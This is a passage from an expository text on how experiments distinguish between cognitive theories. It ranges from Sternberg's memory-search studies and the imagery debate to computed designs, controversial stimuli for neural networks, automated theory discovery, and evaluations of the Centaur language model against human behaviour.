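Townsend and a colleague later applied the design to Sternberg's task. Five people in Belgrade each memorised two nonsense words and, after a delay of 0.7 or 2 seconds, judged whether a test word was one of them. The researchers slowed a comparison by using a memorised word that sounded like the test word. If the test word was NAL, for example, MAL and NAM would take longer to reject than VAS and FAV. The analysis used only trials on which the test word was not one of the memorised words, because people must then complete both comparisons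 to be sure of the answer. Each person contributed several hundred trials for each combination of words and delay, and errors on these trials averaged less than 1%.

One person's contrast had the serial shape at both delays. Another's was almost entirely negative at both, which indicates a parallel search, and the contrasts in that person's average times were −37 and −43 milliseconds. The other three appeared to search serially at the short delay and in parallel at the long one, where their contrasts were −21, −27 and −36 milliseconds. Averaging the results of all five would have made everyone appear to search serially.

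At the longer delay, which Sternberg used, four of the five people appeared to search in parallel. This seriously challenges the general claim that people search memory serially, although two nonsense words are a different load from six digits. The evidence that some people did search serially is weaker, because a parallel search with shared capacity would have produced the same contrast.

The negative contrasts also depend on selective influence. Suppose a person searches serially but spends an extra 30 milliseconds checking whenever at least one word sounds similar. Adding 30 to the serial times with one or two slow comparisons makes the contrast 190 − 150 − 150 + 80, or −30 milliseconds, which is about the size of the effect in the experiment. The full curve could help show that the search was serial, because in this example it would still turn positive among the slowest responses. But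 that positive stretch would be small and easy to miss in noisy data.

Other findings support Sternberg. He reported that holding extra, irrelevant items in memory did not change how reaction times rose with the number of relevant digits, which suggests that the rise reflects searching rather than the effort of remembering. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, Sternberg reviewed fifty years of evidence in 2016 and still considered a serial search that checks every item the best explanation. He may be right about his original procedure, but the linear rise in reaction times that made the theory famous can't establish it.

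Interrupting people might separate the theories more directly. Someone stopped partway through a parallel search may have several partly processed items, whereas someone searching serially should have at most one. Townsend and a colleague looked for this pattern by asking people for a second answer about each item. In a pilot experiment, the results passed the most lenient test of serial processing but did less well on stricter ones. People might also base the second answer on the first, and a person who switches rapidly between items would leave several partly processed while working on only one at a time.

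### Pictures, statements and the processes that use them

Serial and parallel searches differ in how people use information, but theories can also disagree about the form the information takes. For example, John Anderson argued that behaviour can't establish whether mental images resemble pictures or statements.

Anderson used "statement", or "proposition", to mean something abstract that can be true or false and follows rules of formation. "The knight attacks the king" and its French translation would express the same proposition. He used "picture" to mean a spatial array of points with colours and intensities. Several defenders of imagery said that nobody believed in literal pictures in the head. Anderson replied that they had offered no other definite model, and that their comparison of an image to a display on a computer screen still described a picture.

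As with the tilted letters, theories with different representations can predict the same behaviour if they also assume different processes. For example, people might take longer to move their attention between two pieces on an imagined chessboard when the pieces are further apart. A picture theory can explain this if attention crosses the picture at a steady speed, and a statement theory can explain it if the process counts from one stored position to the other.

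Anderson showed that picture theories are just as flexible. Critics had pointed out that people can recall their living room directly from the words "my living room", without searching through a series of pictures, and that they tend to forget meaningful parts of a scene instead of random patches. In response, Anderson described a deliberately crude picture model that could store a chess position, for example, as several overlapping pictures, each showing a meaningful group of pieces, and link them to strings of words. Since the model can find a picture by its label or lose a whole group at once, neither observation refutes it.

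Anderson thought that considerations such as simplicity and efficiency might show whether people have one code for everything or separate codes for words and visual information, but he did not think they could show whether the visual code was pictorial.

Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of mental pictures, published replies in 1979. Hayes-Roth denied that a theory of statements is as credible as a theory of pictures just because it can be made to explain results that support pictures. He also denied that theories of statements are particularly simple, and argued that differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively.

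The Bayes factor partly supports Hayes-Roth's objection about credence, because it penalises a statement theory that would have fitted other results just as well. This penalty doesn't favour the picture theory if its process could be chosen just as freely. Anderson can therefore be right about what is logically possible even if some pairs of theories are not equally credible.

Pylyshyn agreed with Anderson that a theory is testable only if it specifies both a representation and a process, but he was more optimistic about testing such pairs. He thought psychologists, like physicists, should not treat a question as unanswerable just because a rival theory that nobody has formulated might fit the data. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn regarded relative complexity as the main kind of evidence for choosing between programs that give the same answers. If one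 program needs two steps for an easy problem and six for a hard one, while its rival needs three for both, reaction times should help to tell them apart.

That works only if researchers know what counts as a step. A single operation in one theory can be a long sequence of operations in another, so researchers have to identify the person's basic operations before counting steps. Pylyshyn later proposed identifying these operations by checking that they don't change with what a person believes or wants. If people take longer to scan longer distances on an imagined board simply because they believe they should, the times reflect that belief instead of the format of the image. His proposal is demanding, but it gives researchers a way to limit the freedom that Anderson's argument depends on.

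### Evidence from the brain

Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological evidence, and Chatham and Badre give an example of how such evidence might settle the question. Primary visual cortex represents visual features in a picture-like way, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring parts of the scene. Purely abstract statements are very unlikely to depend on this area, so if people can't form mental images without it, at least part of the representation is probably pictorial.

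Kosslyn (1994) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people pictured large and small objects. The large and small images produced activity in different parts of the brain, as they might if a larger image takes up more of a picture-like area. Using the same task for both sizes avoided comparing tasks that differ in many ways. The researchers also checked that response times showed the effects expected when people use imagery, in case participants had found another way to do the task. So the brain evidence relied partly on the kind of behavioural evidence it was supposed to supplement.

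Activity in visual cortex doesn't by itself show that people need the area to imagine something. An abstract process might produce the image, with the activity as a by-product. Disrupting the area with magnetic pulses tests this better, but if people then perform worse, researchers still have to rule out effects on neighbouring areas or on general concentration. They also have to assume that the rest of the brain uses the layout of activity as a picture, because something can have a spatial layout without being used as a picture, as a list of words on a page does.

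Chatham and Badre accept that a theory of thinking predicts nothing about the brain until someone assumes how its parts correspond to brain activity. They follow another researcher in calling this assumption a "neural embellishment", and compare it to the assumptions that connect a theory to behaviour, such as that a longer reaction time is a sign of more processing. Some critics believe that brain data are irrelevant to theories of thinking, because the same process could run on many kinds of hardware. Chatham and Badre regard the strongest version of this argument as circular, because it starts by defining such theories as ones that contain no claims about the brain.

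Their answer to the critics is persuasive, but it shows how much the added assumption matters. Suppose activity in visual cortex during imagery has a probability of 80% under a picture theory and 40% under a statement theory. Finding the activity then favours the picture theory by a factor of 2. If supporters of the statement theory expect the same activity as a by-product, they can also assign it 80%, and the factor falls to 1. Their expectation would carry more weight if they had stated it before the experiment or supported it with separate evidence.

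Brain measurements can still reveal things that reaction times can't, including activity during imagery when the person makes no response. Whether they can separate two theories depends on how the theories differ. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow over several seconds, is well suited to finding where a large or small mental image produces activity, but poorly suited to showing directly whether two comparisons of about 40 milliseconds happen together or one after the other. A faster recording might show this, but only if researchers could tell which activity belonged to which item and rule out the possibility that the brain was switching between items too quickly for the recording to follow.

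## Experiments computed to make models disagree

Most of the altered conditions so far, such as letting a virtual ball fall in a straight line or moving a brick that neither billiard ball touches, came from a researcher's insight. Insight becomes less reliable when the theories are long computer programs or when there are many of them. A computer can instead work out what each theory predicts for thousands of possible experiments and pick the experiment that should reveal most about which theory is right.

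### How much an experiment should reveal

The usual measure of a design's value is its expected information. This is the mutual information between the true model and the response, or how much the response should reduce uncertainty about the model on average. Let m be a model, y a response and d a design. Then

expected information = sum of p(m) × p(y | m, d) × log₂[p(m | y, d) / p(m)]

where the sum covers every combination of model and response, p(m) is the probability of the model before the experiment, and p(m | y, d) is its probability afterwards. A Bayes factor measures the evidence once the data are in, whereas expected information estimates its value beforehand. With two equally likely models, the most that any experiment can provide is 1 bit. In the shop with the cheaper item always on the left, a purchase provides 0 bits, and swapping the two items raises this to 0.53.

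The best design sometimes has a smaller difference between the theories' predictions than another design would. Suppose a player has just used one of two slot machines and can return to it or try the other. Under a reward theory, players nearly always return to a machine that has paid and usually leave one that hasn't. Under a habit theory, they return 65% of the time, whether or not it paid. The experimenter thinks the two theories are equally likely and can choose whether the first machine pays.

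| | Machine fails to pay | Machine pays |
|---|---|---|
| Player returns, under the reward theory | 25% | 99% |
| Player returns, under the habit theory | 65% | 65% |
| Probability of the reward theory if the player returns | 28% | 60% |
| Probability of the reward theory if the player leaves | 68% | 3% |
| Expected information | 0.12 bits | 0.17 bits |

For the machine that pays, the four terms are 0.135 and −0.021 for the reward theory and −0.109 and 0.168 for the habit theory, which add up to 0.173. The theories' predictions are closer together than for the losing machine (34 percentage points apart instead of 40), but if a player leaves the machine after a win, that choice almost rules out the reward theory.

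That result depends on the auxiliary assumption that, under the reward theory, 1% of players leave a paying machine. If 10% left, the paying machine would provide only 0.07 bits and the losing machine would be the better choice.

### Models that a computer can only simulate

The formula requires the probability of each response under each model. Calculating this is often impractical when a model includes hidden steps, such as a player's unrecorded changes of mood, because the calculation has to cover every possible sequence of those steps. A computer can still run the model and record its responses.

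Valentin and colleagues use such simulations to train a neural network. The network receives the name of a model and a set of responses, and outputs a score, T. Some of its training examples are matched, meaning that the named model produced the responses, and others pair the responses with a model picked at random. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of T over matched pairs − average of e^(T − 1) over random pairs

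Apart from sampling error, the result can't exceed the true expected information, so raising it brings the estimate closer to the true value. With perfect scores, T equals 1 + ln[p(m | y, d) / p(m)]. The second average is then 1 and the first is 1 plus the expected information, so the difference is the expected information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The computer repeats this for other designs, using the results so far to decide which to try next. After the real experiment, the same network can estimate how probable each model is for each participant.

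They tried the method on a task with three slot machines, in which people made 30 choices per block. Psychologists call this a bandit task. The researchers compared three models:

- People return to a machine that has just paid, and otherwise choose each machine according to how likely it seems to be the best.
- People usually choose the machine that has paid best so far, but also tend to repeat their last choice, or to avoid it.
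- People move between a hidden state in which they explore and another in which they exploit what they know.

The computer chose extreme chances of paying for the machines, where experimenters usually choose moderate ones. In one block, two machines never paid and the third paid 60% of the time. In the other, two machines always paid and the third never did. A player gains nothing by switching between two machines that always pay, so switching between them is good evidence of a tendency to avoid repeating a choice. With machines that pay unpredictably, the same switch could be a reaction to a loss.

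The researchers then randomly assigned 326 people to the computed designs or to more conventional ones. The computed designs generally left less uncertainty about which model described each person, but they also changed the answer:

| Model that best described the participant | Computed designs | Conventional designs |
|---|---|---|
| Return after a win | 37% | 36% |
| Best machine, plus repeating or avoiding | 45% | 14% |
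| Hidden states | 18% | 51% |

People were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been similar. Some of the difference in results may come from misclassification, since the conventional designs identified the right model considerably less often in simulations. Valentin and colleagues suggest that people may also have used different strategies when the machines were reliable. If so, neither column shows how people choose in general.

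A computer can also choose each trial based on the participant's earlier answers. Aushev, Clarte and colleagues (2023), in *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection*, developed a way to do this for models that can only be simulated. Their method took less than a minute in most tests, compared with about an hour for competing methods, but they tested it only on simulated participants. Valentin and colleagues warn that real participants may notice that the experiment is responding to them and behave differently.

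### Images that two networks label differently

This kind of search is well suited to neural networks that recognise objects, which vision scientists have proposed as models of human perception. Networks that label ordinary images accurately must mostly agree with one another and with people, but they may rely on quite different features. For example, owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera that people wouldn't notice.

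Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, had a computer create images that one network labels as one thing and a second network as another. To find an image that network A labels a 7 and network B labels a 3, the computer starts with random noise and changes the pixels in small steps to increase the score

min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

Here p_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to the image containing a 7, and the score is the smallest of the four numbers. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.05 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 7, the score is 0.8. If both networks give a high probability to a 7 and a low one to a 3, the score is close to 0. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75. A person's judgement about such an image can't agree with both networks, so it is evidence against at least one of them. Golan and colleagues would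 have preferred to maximise expected information, but found that too difficult to calculate for networks of this kind.

Their first experiment compared nine networks trained on handwritten digits. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. The second experiment compared seven networks trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Two groups of 30 people took part, and each group saw a different set of 420 controversial images along with 60 ordinary ones.

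Images computed to make two standard networks disagree usually looked meaningless to people, even though each network confidently found an object in them. These networks are discriminative, meaning they learn only to match images to labels. A generative network also learns what images of each kind look like. In the digit experiment, the network whose ratings best matched people's was generative. In the photograph experiment, the best network combined both approaches. It had the same architecture as one of the discriminative networks, so architecture can't explain why it did better than that one.

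People don't agree perfectly with one another, so even a correct model could not predict every rating. The researchers therefore calculated how well the average rating of the other participants predicted each person's ratings. All 16 networks fell significantly below this noise ceiling. The winning networks also did worse on ordinary images than some of the discriminative networks. A correct model should do well on both kinds of image, so the result is stronger evidence that the losing networks are wrong than that the winning ones are right.

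### Sentences that two language models rank differently

These networks are now old, and so are the language models in a later version of the experiment. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 native English speakers which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to come across. They compared the answers with the probabilities nine language models gave the sentences. The models ranged from a table of how often pairs of words occur together to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

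With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices, and even the table of word pairs did quite well. The researchers then searched the same kind of material for sentence pairs that two models ranked in opposite orders. On these pairs the models differed clearly, and GPT-2 and a model called RoBERTa did best.

They also had a computer create new sentences by replacing words one at a time, for example to make a sentence less probable under one model while keeping it at least as probable under another. "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". The artificial pairs separated the models further, and the weakest models matched people's choices less than half the time. GPT-2 was the only model not significantly below the noise ceiling on these pairs, although it was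 below the ceiling when the researchers analysed all trials together.

People also compared artificial sentences with the natural ones they came from. For all nine models, people tended to choose the original even when the model rated the artificial sentence at least as probable. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-2 accounted for about 100% of the explainable variation in brain responses to natural sentences. Golan and colleagues point out that those researchers had fitted GPT-2's internal activity to the brain data, which can pick out a part of the model that matches people even when the model's overall output does not.

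### Newer networks and a ceiling they still miss

Some of the networks that came closest to people in the photograph experiment had undergone adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to fool it until its labels become stable. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger networks trained this way label images as people do. They compared four of these networks, each of which distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object in photographs.

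To avoid meaningless images, the researchers searched only among pictures that an image generator could produce. A computer tried 22 sets of instructions to the generator at a time and kept adjusting them towards those whose images made two networks disagree most. This required only the networks' outputs. The search produced 1,008 images with object-like shapes. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two networks' labels, such as "lion" and "race car".

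Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed to test it. The majority choice of the other participants predicted each person's answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people who saw an image gave the same answer, the networks did no better than chance.

The four scores had to average about 50%, because two networks label each image differently and people choose between only those two labels, so every answer matches exactly one of the two networks. But the scores didn't have to be so similar. In simulations where people's preferences followed one of the networks, that network scored at least 85% and the others' scores fell. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four networks labels these images as people do, but not how much each one's labelling differs from people's.

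Networks that had no part in creating an image are a better test of how closely networks match people. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 such networks, which agreed with people 61% to 73% of the time. On average, a network agreed with an individual participant on 67% of images, while two participants agreed with each other on 81%. Networks that were harder to fool did not match people any better.

The comparison still favours people in one respect, because nobody can design an image to exploit the quirks of one participant's vision. If that were possible, individuals might also have odd failures that others don't share.

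The result also covers only discriminative networks with one kind of adversarial training. Reznik and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers built from text-to-image generators make errors similar to people's, but nobody has yet tested them this way on such a wide range of objects.

Whether an experiment can identify the right model depends on how the models are fitted to the data as well as on the choice of images. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, examined the common practice of adjusting a network to human data before comparing it with others. They fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then had each network produce a set of artificial answers as variable as people's, and fitted all 20 networks to each set. The network that had produced a set fitted it best less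 than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers.

This is far better than the 5% expected from guessing, but it means that researchers can't rely on more data of the same kind to find the right model. The fitting changes how each network represents the objects, which makes the networks more alike and is a practical form of the mimicry Anderson described. The controversial images largely avoid this problem because the networks' labels are fixed before anyone sees the images. If researchers refitted the networks to people's answers afterwards, much of the disagreement might disappear.

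### Programs that write the theories as well

In all these experiments, people supplied the models. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, describe a system called AutoCog that also writes new ones. A researcher gives it a task, limits on the experiments it can run and two starting theories written as computer programs. Agents built on a large language model then repeat four steps:

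1. For each theory, an agent proposes an experiment in which that theory should do better than its rival, along with a way of measuring the difference. The system simulates 25 participants under each theory to check that the measure would distinguish them.
2. The system recruits 25 people online for each experiment.
3. It compares what people did with what simulated participants do under each theory, and an agent judges which theory did worse and why.
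4. An agent revises or replaces the weaker theory, and the new version has to account for the earlier experiments as well.

The task was to choose the better of two products from experts' ratings, given how reliable each expert was. Three well-known theories describe how people make such choices. In take-the-best, people follow the most reliable expert who rates the products differently. In tallying, they count the experts in favour of each product. In the weighted-additive theory, they add up each product's ratings, weighted by the experts' reliability.

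Jagadish and colleagues first checked that AutoCog could rediscover a known rule from simulated choices. When they replaced its experiments with random ones, it still found take-the-best in all three attempts, but never found "repeat the previous choice" or "follow the least reliable expert". With its own experiments, it found the repetition rule in all three attempts and the least-reliable-expert rule in two. The test was small, but it suggests that choosing the right experiments matters most when the true rule is unexpected.

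AutoCog then ran ten experiments with 250 people, using ratings that were either good or bad. Its best theory was that people raise each expert's reliability to a power, k, before using it as a weight. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time favours product A, while experts who are right 70% and 60% of the time favour product B. With k = 0, every expert counts equally and B wins by 2 to 1, as in tallying. With k = 1, B wins by 1.3 to 0.9, as in the weighted-additive theory. With k = 5, A wins by 0.59 to 0.25, as in take-the-best.

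Over the five cycles, the typical error in predicting what proportion of people would choose a product fell from about 30 percentage points to 10. On an older set of human data that AutoCog had not used, its theory had an error of about 19 points, compared with 23 for the weighted-additive theory. AutoCog's theory generalises, but its advantage on the older data is modest. Other researchers had already used AI to arrive at a similar theory.

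A second run of ten experiments used ratings on a numerical scale. This time the leading theory was that higher ratings bring diminishing returns, so the step from 0 to 1 matters more than the step from 4 to 5. The researchers registered three predictions in advance and tested them on 150 new people. In one experiment, people's choices matched the new theory more often than each of the three older ones when the predictions conflicted. In another, people chose the product with the advantage at the low end of the scale 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if every step mattered equally. The theory also predicted that raising all the ratings would weaken people's preferences, but they weakened by only 3 percentage points, and the margin of error included no effect.

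This is good evidence against the older theories, but the follow-up did not test another theory from AutoCog's second run, in which people care only whether a rating reaches some threshold. That theory had the same average error as the diminishing-returns theory, but the researchers preferred diminishing returns because the threshold theory too often predicted a near-even split. The threshold theory can also explain why a step at the low end matters more, if most people's thresholds are low. Diminishing returns are already familiar from research on how people value money, as Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge, although the older theories of this task don't include them.

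A similar system, Auto-Psych, chooses questions by how much information their answers are expected to give. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) used it to study, among other things, which of two sequences of coin flips people think looks more random. After nine experiments with 359 people, the system's best theory predicted the answers much better than four theories from the literature. But it had 17 adjustable numbers for the group and six more for each participant, while the most complex of the four published theories had seven in total. Prystawski and colleagues found that much of this complexity was needed to fit the data well, but it also makes the theory harder to understand and better able to mimic others.

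### When the right model is missing

The best experiment for separating two theories may be useless for finding a third. Suppose slot-machine players actually move on out of curiosity, and return to a machine 65% of the time after a win but only 20% after a loss. The computer chose the machine that pays, where this theory and the habit theory make the same prediction. It rejected the losing machine, where their predictions differ.

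Aushev and colleagues assume that the researcher already knows all the candidate models. Valentin and colleagues warn that data from a narrowly optimised experiment may be less useful if someone later proposes a better model. They suggest running several different designs with high expected information instead of only the best one. In the example, this would mean using both machines, which would be somewhat less efficient if one of the original theories is right.

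Expected information, like a Bayes factor, compares only the models supplied, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. The noise ceiling also offers some protection against this. All 16 image networks fell below it, which showed that each was missing something, though not what. The ceiling would not have revealed the flaw in a model that predicted people's responses perfectly in the chosen experiments for the wrong reasons.

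AutoCog can add missing theories, but only within the task and the kinds of program that its users allow. Its language model is also more likely to suggest ideas that are common in its training data. For two unconventional rules, one of which was to go against the majority of the experts, AutoCog needed 20 cycles instead of five to produce theories that behaved similarly to the rules. With people, each cycle requires another 50 participants, and nobody knows in advance how many cycles will be enough.

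### When the stimuli are too strange

A computer search for cases where models disagree may produce situations people never meet, and people may handle these differently from everyday ones. Golan and colleagues accept that two artificial sentences can be wrong in different ways, so people choosing between them must weigh one fault against another. They may not need to do this when judging which of two normal sentences is more likely. The researchers note that participants still agreed with one another more than with any of the models. This shows that the answers weren't random, but participants could all have switched to the same unusual way of answering.

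A better reply comes from the language experiment, where the researchers found many of their controversial pairs among sentences that people had written. The models ranked in much the same order on these pairs as on the artificial ones, with GPT-2 and RoBERTa near the top and the table of word pairs near the bottom. So the ranking can't be due to people reading strange sentences differently.

The objection is stronger for the images and the slot machines. The networks that best matched people on the controversial images were not the best on ordinary ones, and the most common strategy among players depended on how the machines paid. To test whether strangeness is responsible, researchers could limit how far the computed experiments depart from ordinary conditions, then relax the limit in stages. If the same model keeps matching people best as the stimuli become stranger, its success probably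 doesn't depend on their strangeness. If a different model becomes the best match, the stage at which that happens would show how far from ordinary conditions the first result can be trusted.

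## Comparing language models with people

Researchers can test an image-labelling network in only a few kinds of experiment, but they can test a large language model in almost any experiment they can describe in words. This range makes it easy to mistake a model that gives the same answers as people for a theory of how people think, when a model can perform as well as people without working the way they do.

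Suppose a person and a model each get eight of ten questions right. They may be using similar methods if they miss the same two questions, but probably aren't if they miss different ones. A model that gets all ten right performs better than the person but is a worse guide to how the person thinks. Even identical mistakes wouldn't prove that the methods are the same, because, as Anderson argued about mental images, different processes can produce the same behaviour.

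### A model trained on ten million choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model meant to predict what people do in any experiment that words can describe. They gathered the results of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people had made more than ten million choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. A turn at a slot machine, for example, became a sentence giving the key the person pressed and the points they won.

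The researchers began with Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta already trained to predict ordinary text. They left its existing parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took five days on a single processor. It corrected only errors in predicting people's responses, so the model learnt to predict choices and not the wording of the instructions.

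To score a model, Binz and colleagues took the probability, p, that it gave to each choice a person actually made, and calculated

L = −(average of ln p)

Lower scores are better, and a score of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L). Centaur scored 0.44, or 64%, on people whose data it had not seen. The table gives the same conversion for the other tests. The specialised models are established theories of each task, written as computer programs.

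| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The structure (three slot machines instead of two) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 19% | 15% | No model available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in every experiment but one. Its uncertainty about a choice also predicted people's response times somewhat better than the other models' uncertainty did. In the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*, Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who did not work on Centaur, said it was the first model to do all these types of tasks "just like a human subject".

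Some comparisons were easier for the language model to win than others. Guessing among three slot machines gives each choice a probability of 33%, so the specialised model had barely transferred to the new task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers normally fit a specialised model to each person and test it on more of that person's choices. Testing it on people it wasn't fitted to therefore puts it at a disadvantage.

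Binz and colleagues claim that their language model, Centaur, captures human behaviour across many domains, but not that it is a unified theory of the mind. They describe turning it into such a theory as the next step, and they give an example of how it might help. In the example, people choose between two products using experts' ratings, a task that Jagadish and colleagues later gave to AutoCog. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the data and suggested that people choose the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the three older theories of the task but much worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better).

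The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies brought the score to 71.7, level with Centaur. The researchers used Centaur here to measure how much a simple theory was missing, so it had to predict people's choices well but didn't have to work as people do.

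### Predicting a choice and making one

A model can predict people's choices well without being able to behave like a person. Suppose someone plays two slot machines 100 times. The first machine is better until the 50th turn, when the machines swap their chances of paying. The person notices after a few losses and plays the second machine from turn 54 on. A model that always gives 95% probability to the person's previous choice, whether or not it paid, gives 95% to the actual choice on 98 of the 99 turns after the first. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the actual choices over those 99 turns is 92%.

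That model has learnt nothing about rewards. If it plays the game itself, it switches machines about five times, at moments unrelated to winning or losing. A model that also predicted the person's switch with 95% confidence would improve the average score only from 0.08 to 0.05, although the experimenter designed the task to observe that switch.

Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task like this. To measure prediction, they gave it each player's earlier choices and asked for the next one. To measure behaviour, they let it play 32 games in which it saw only its own earlier choices and their results. Centaur predicted better than Llama, but when it played, it responded more weakly to the swap than Llama did. In some games it stayed with the first machine throughout. The experiment shows that Centaur can predict players' choices well without playing as they do. It doesn't compare Centaur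 directly with people, because the players it predicted were simulated and followed a standard learning rule.

In the second task, the horizon task, people first see four results from two slot machines and then make either one free choice or six. People explore more at the start when they have six choices, because they can use what they learn. Centaur had trained on this task and predicted real participants' choices about as well as the specialised model did. But when Centaur played the task itself, it did not explore more at the start when it had six choices, and its choices did not improve over the six turns as people's did.

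Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite. They considered letting a model play by itself a much stronger test than prediction, and had run that test on the same task. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points against 52.8 for people, and seemed to explore about as much. The reward comparison is compatible with the later result. A player who picks the better machine 70% of the time throughout the game earns the same on average as one who improves steadily from 60% to 80%, but only the second is learning during the game. The two results about exploration are harder to reconcile, and both teams would need to apply their measures to the same games to do so.

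Namazova and colleagues also used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Participants work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and must adapt when the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. The specialised model also predicted people better than Centaur did. So Centaur's success with a third slot machine may not extend to tasks that differ more from those it was trained on.

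### Taking the task away

If Centaur relies on habits in people's choices, it should do well even without a description of the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it still outperformed specialised models when they removed that description. In other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models when they removed the history of choices instead. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

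Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of them, people learn which trees grow well in which garden by accepting or rejecting each tree. The researchers changed the text in three ways:

| What Centaur saw | Compared with specialised models |
|---|---|
| Events and choices, but no instructions | Better on all four tasks |
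| Events and choices, with an instruction always to answer "J" | Better on all four tasks |
| Only the sequence of keys pressed | Better on two of the four |

Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and exploits statistical patterns instead. The result with only the keys is good evidence that such patterns are enough to beat specialised models on some tasks, since nothing else remained. It also reveals a weakness in the specialised models, which had the full task and still did worse. They may leave out something real about people, such as a tendency to repeat themselves.

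The other two changes are less telling. Even without instructions, a human reader could work out the task, because the text still describes each tree, what the person did and how many points they would have won by doing otherwise. When the instruction is to answer "J", the text shows a person who often presses another key. Centaur was trained to predict what the person in the text does next, so a good prediction would be that they will keep ignoring the instruction. To test whether Centaur follows instructions, researchers would need to compare people who received different instructions and see whether Centaur's predictions change with those people's choices.

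Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it uses some of what the researchers removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the critique does not refute the broader programme but does "shift the burden of proof", which seems right. Centaur's creators had not answered Live Science's questions about the new findings when the article was published.

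### Experiments that a model may have read about

Unlike most human participants, a language model may have read about an experiment before taking part in it. In a famous experiment on framing, most people choose the safe option when two options are described in terms of gains, but gamble when the same options are described in terms of losses. A model that decides as people do will switch between the options, but so will a model that has read about the result in a textbook and repeats it. If both are equally likely to switch, the Bayes factor between these two explanations is 1, however many times the experimenter repeats the original problem.

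Rewording a framing problem may not be enough, because a model that recognises the problem in any words can still give the textbook answer. It is better to change the problem so that people respond differently. For example, the experimenter could improve the odds of the gamble until most people take it under both descriptions. A model that repeats the textbook result would still choose differently under the two descriptions, while one that decides as people do would take the gamble both times. The experimenter has to run the new version with people as well, because there is no published result to look up.

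Two research groups have looked for signs that models had memorised published experiments. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COGGYM*, showed models the materials from published experiments and asked for the title of the paper. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models' answers did not match people's significantly better on the studies whose titles they came closer to naming. This is reassuring, but a model can give an experiment's results correctly even when it cannot give the paper's title.

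*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 12 classic studies published between 1946 and 2007, which the models overwhelmingly recognised. Paraphrasing the tasks or removing identifying details changed the main score by at most 5.2 percentage points. Liu, Shang and colleagues argue that memory can't explain their results, because a model that remembered the findings should have scored well and most scored badly. On the framing problem, models often chose the safe option under both descriptions, so a model can evidently recognise a study without behaving like its participants. But memory could also distort a model's answers without making them more accurate, for instance by leading it to exaggerate the behaviour it expects from a participant.

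### Hundreds of experiments at once

Wu and colleagues built CogGym to measure how closely models resemble people on a much larger scale. It contains 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly about everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident or what someone wants. Some use text and others use images or videos. An AI agent converts each experiment into a file in a standard format, and a researcher checks it against the original. The platform then uses the same file to generate a web page for people and a prompt for models.

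The researchers gave the experiments to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, asking each question ten times. Their main score is R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's. They estimated the noise ceiling by comparing one half of the human participants with the other.

| Material | Best model | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
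| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

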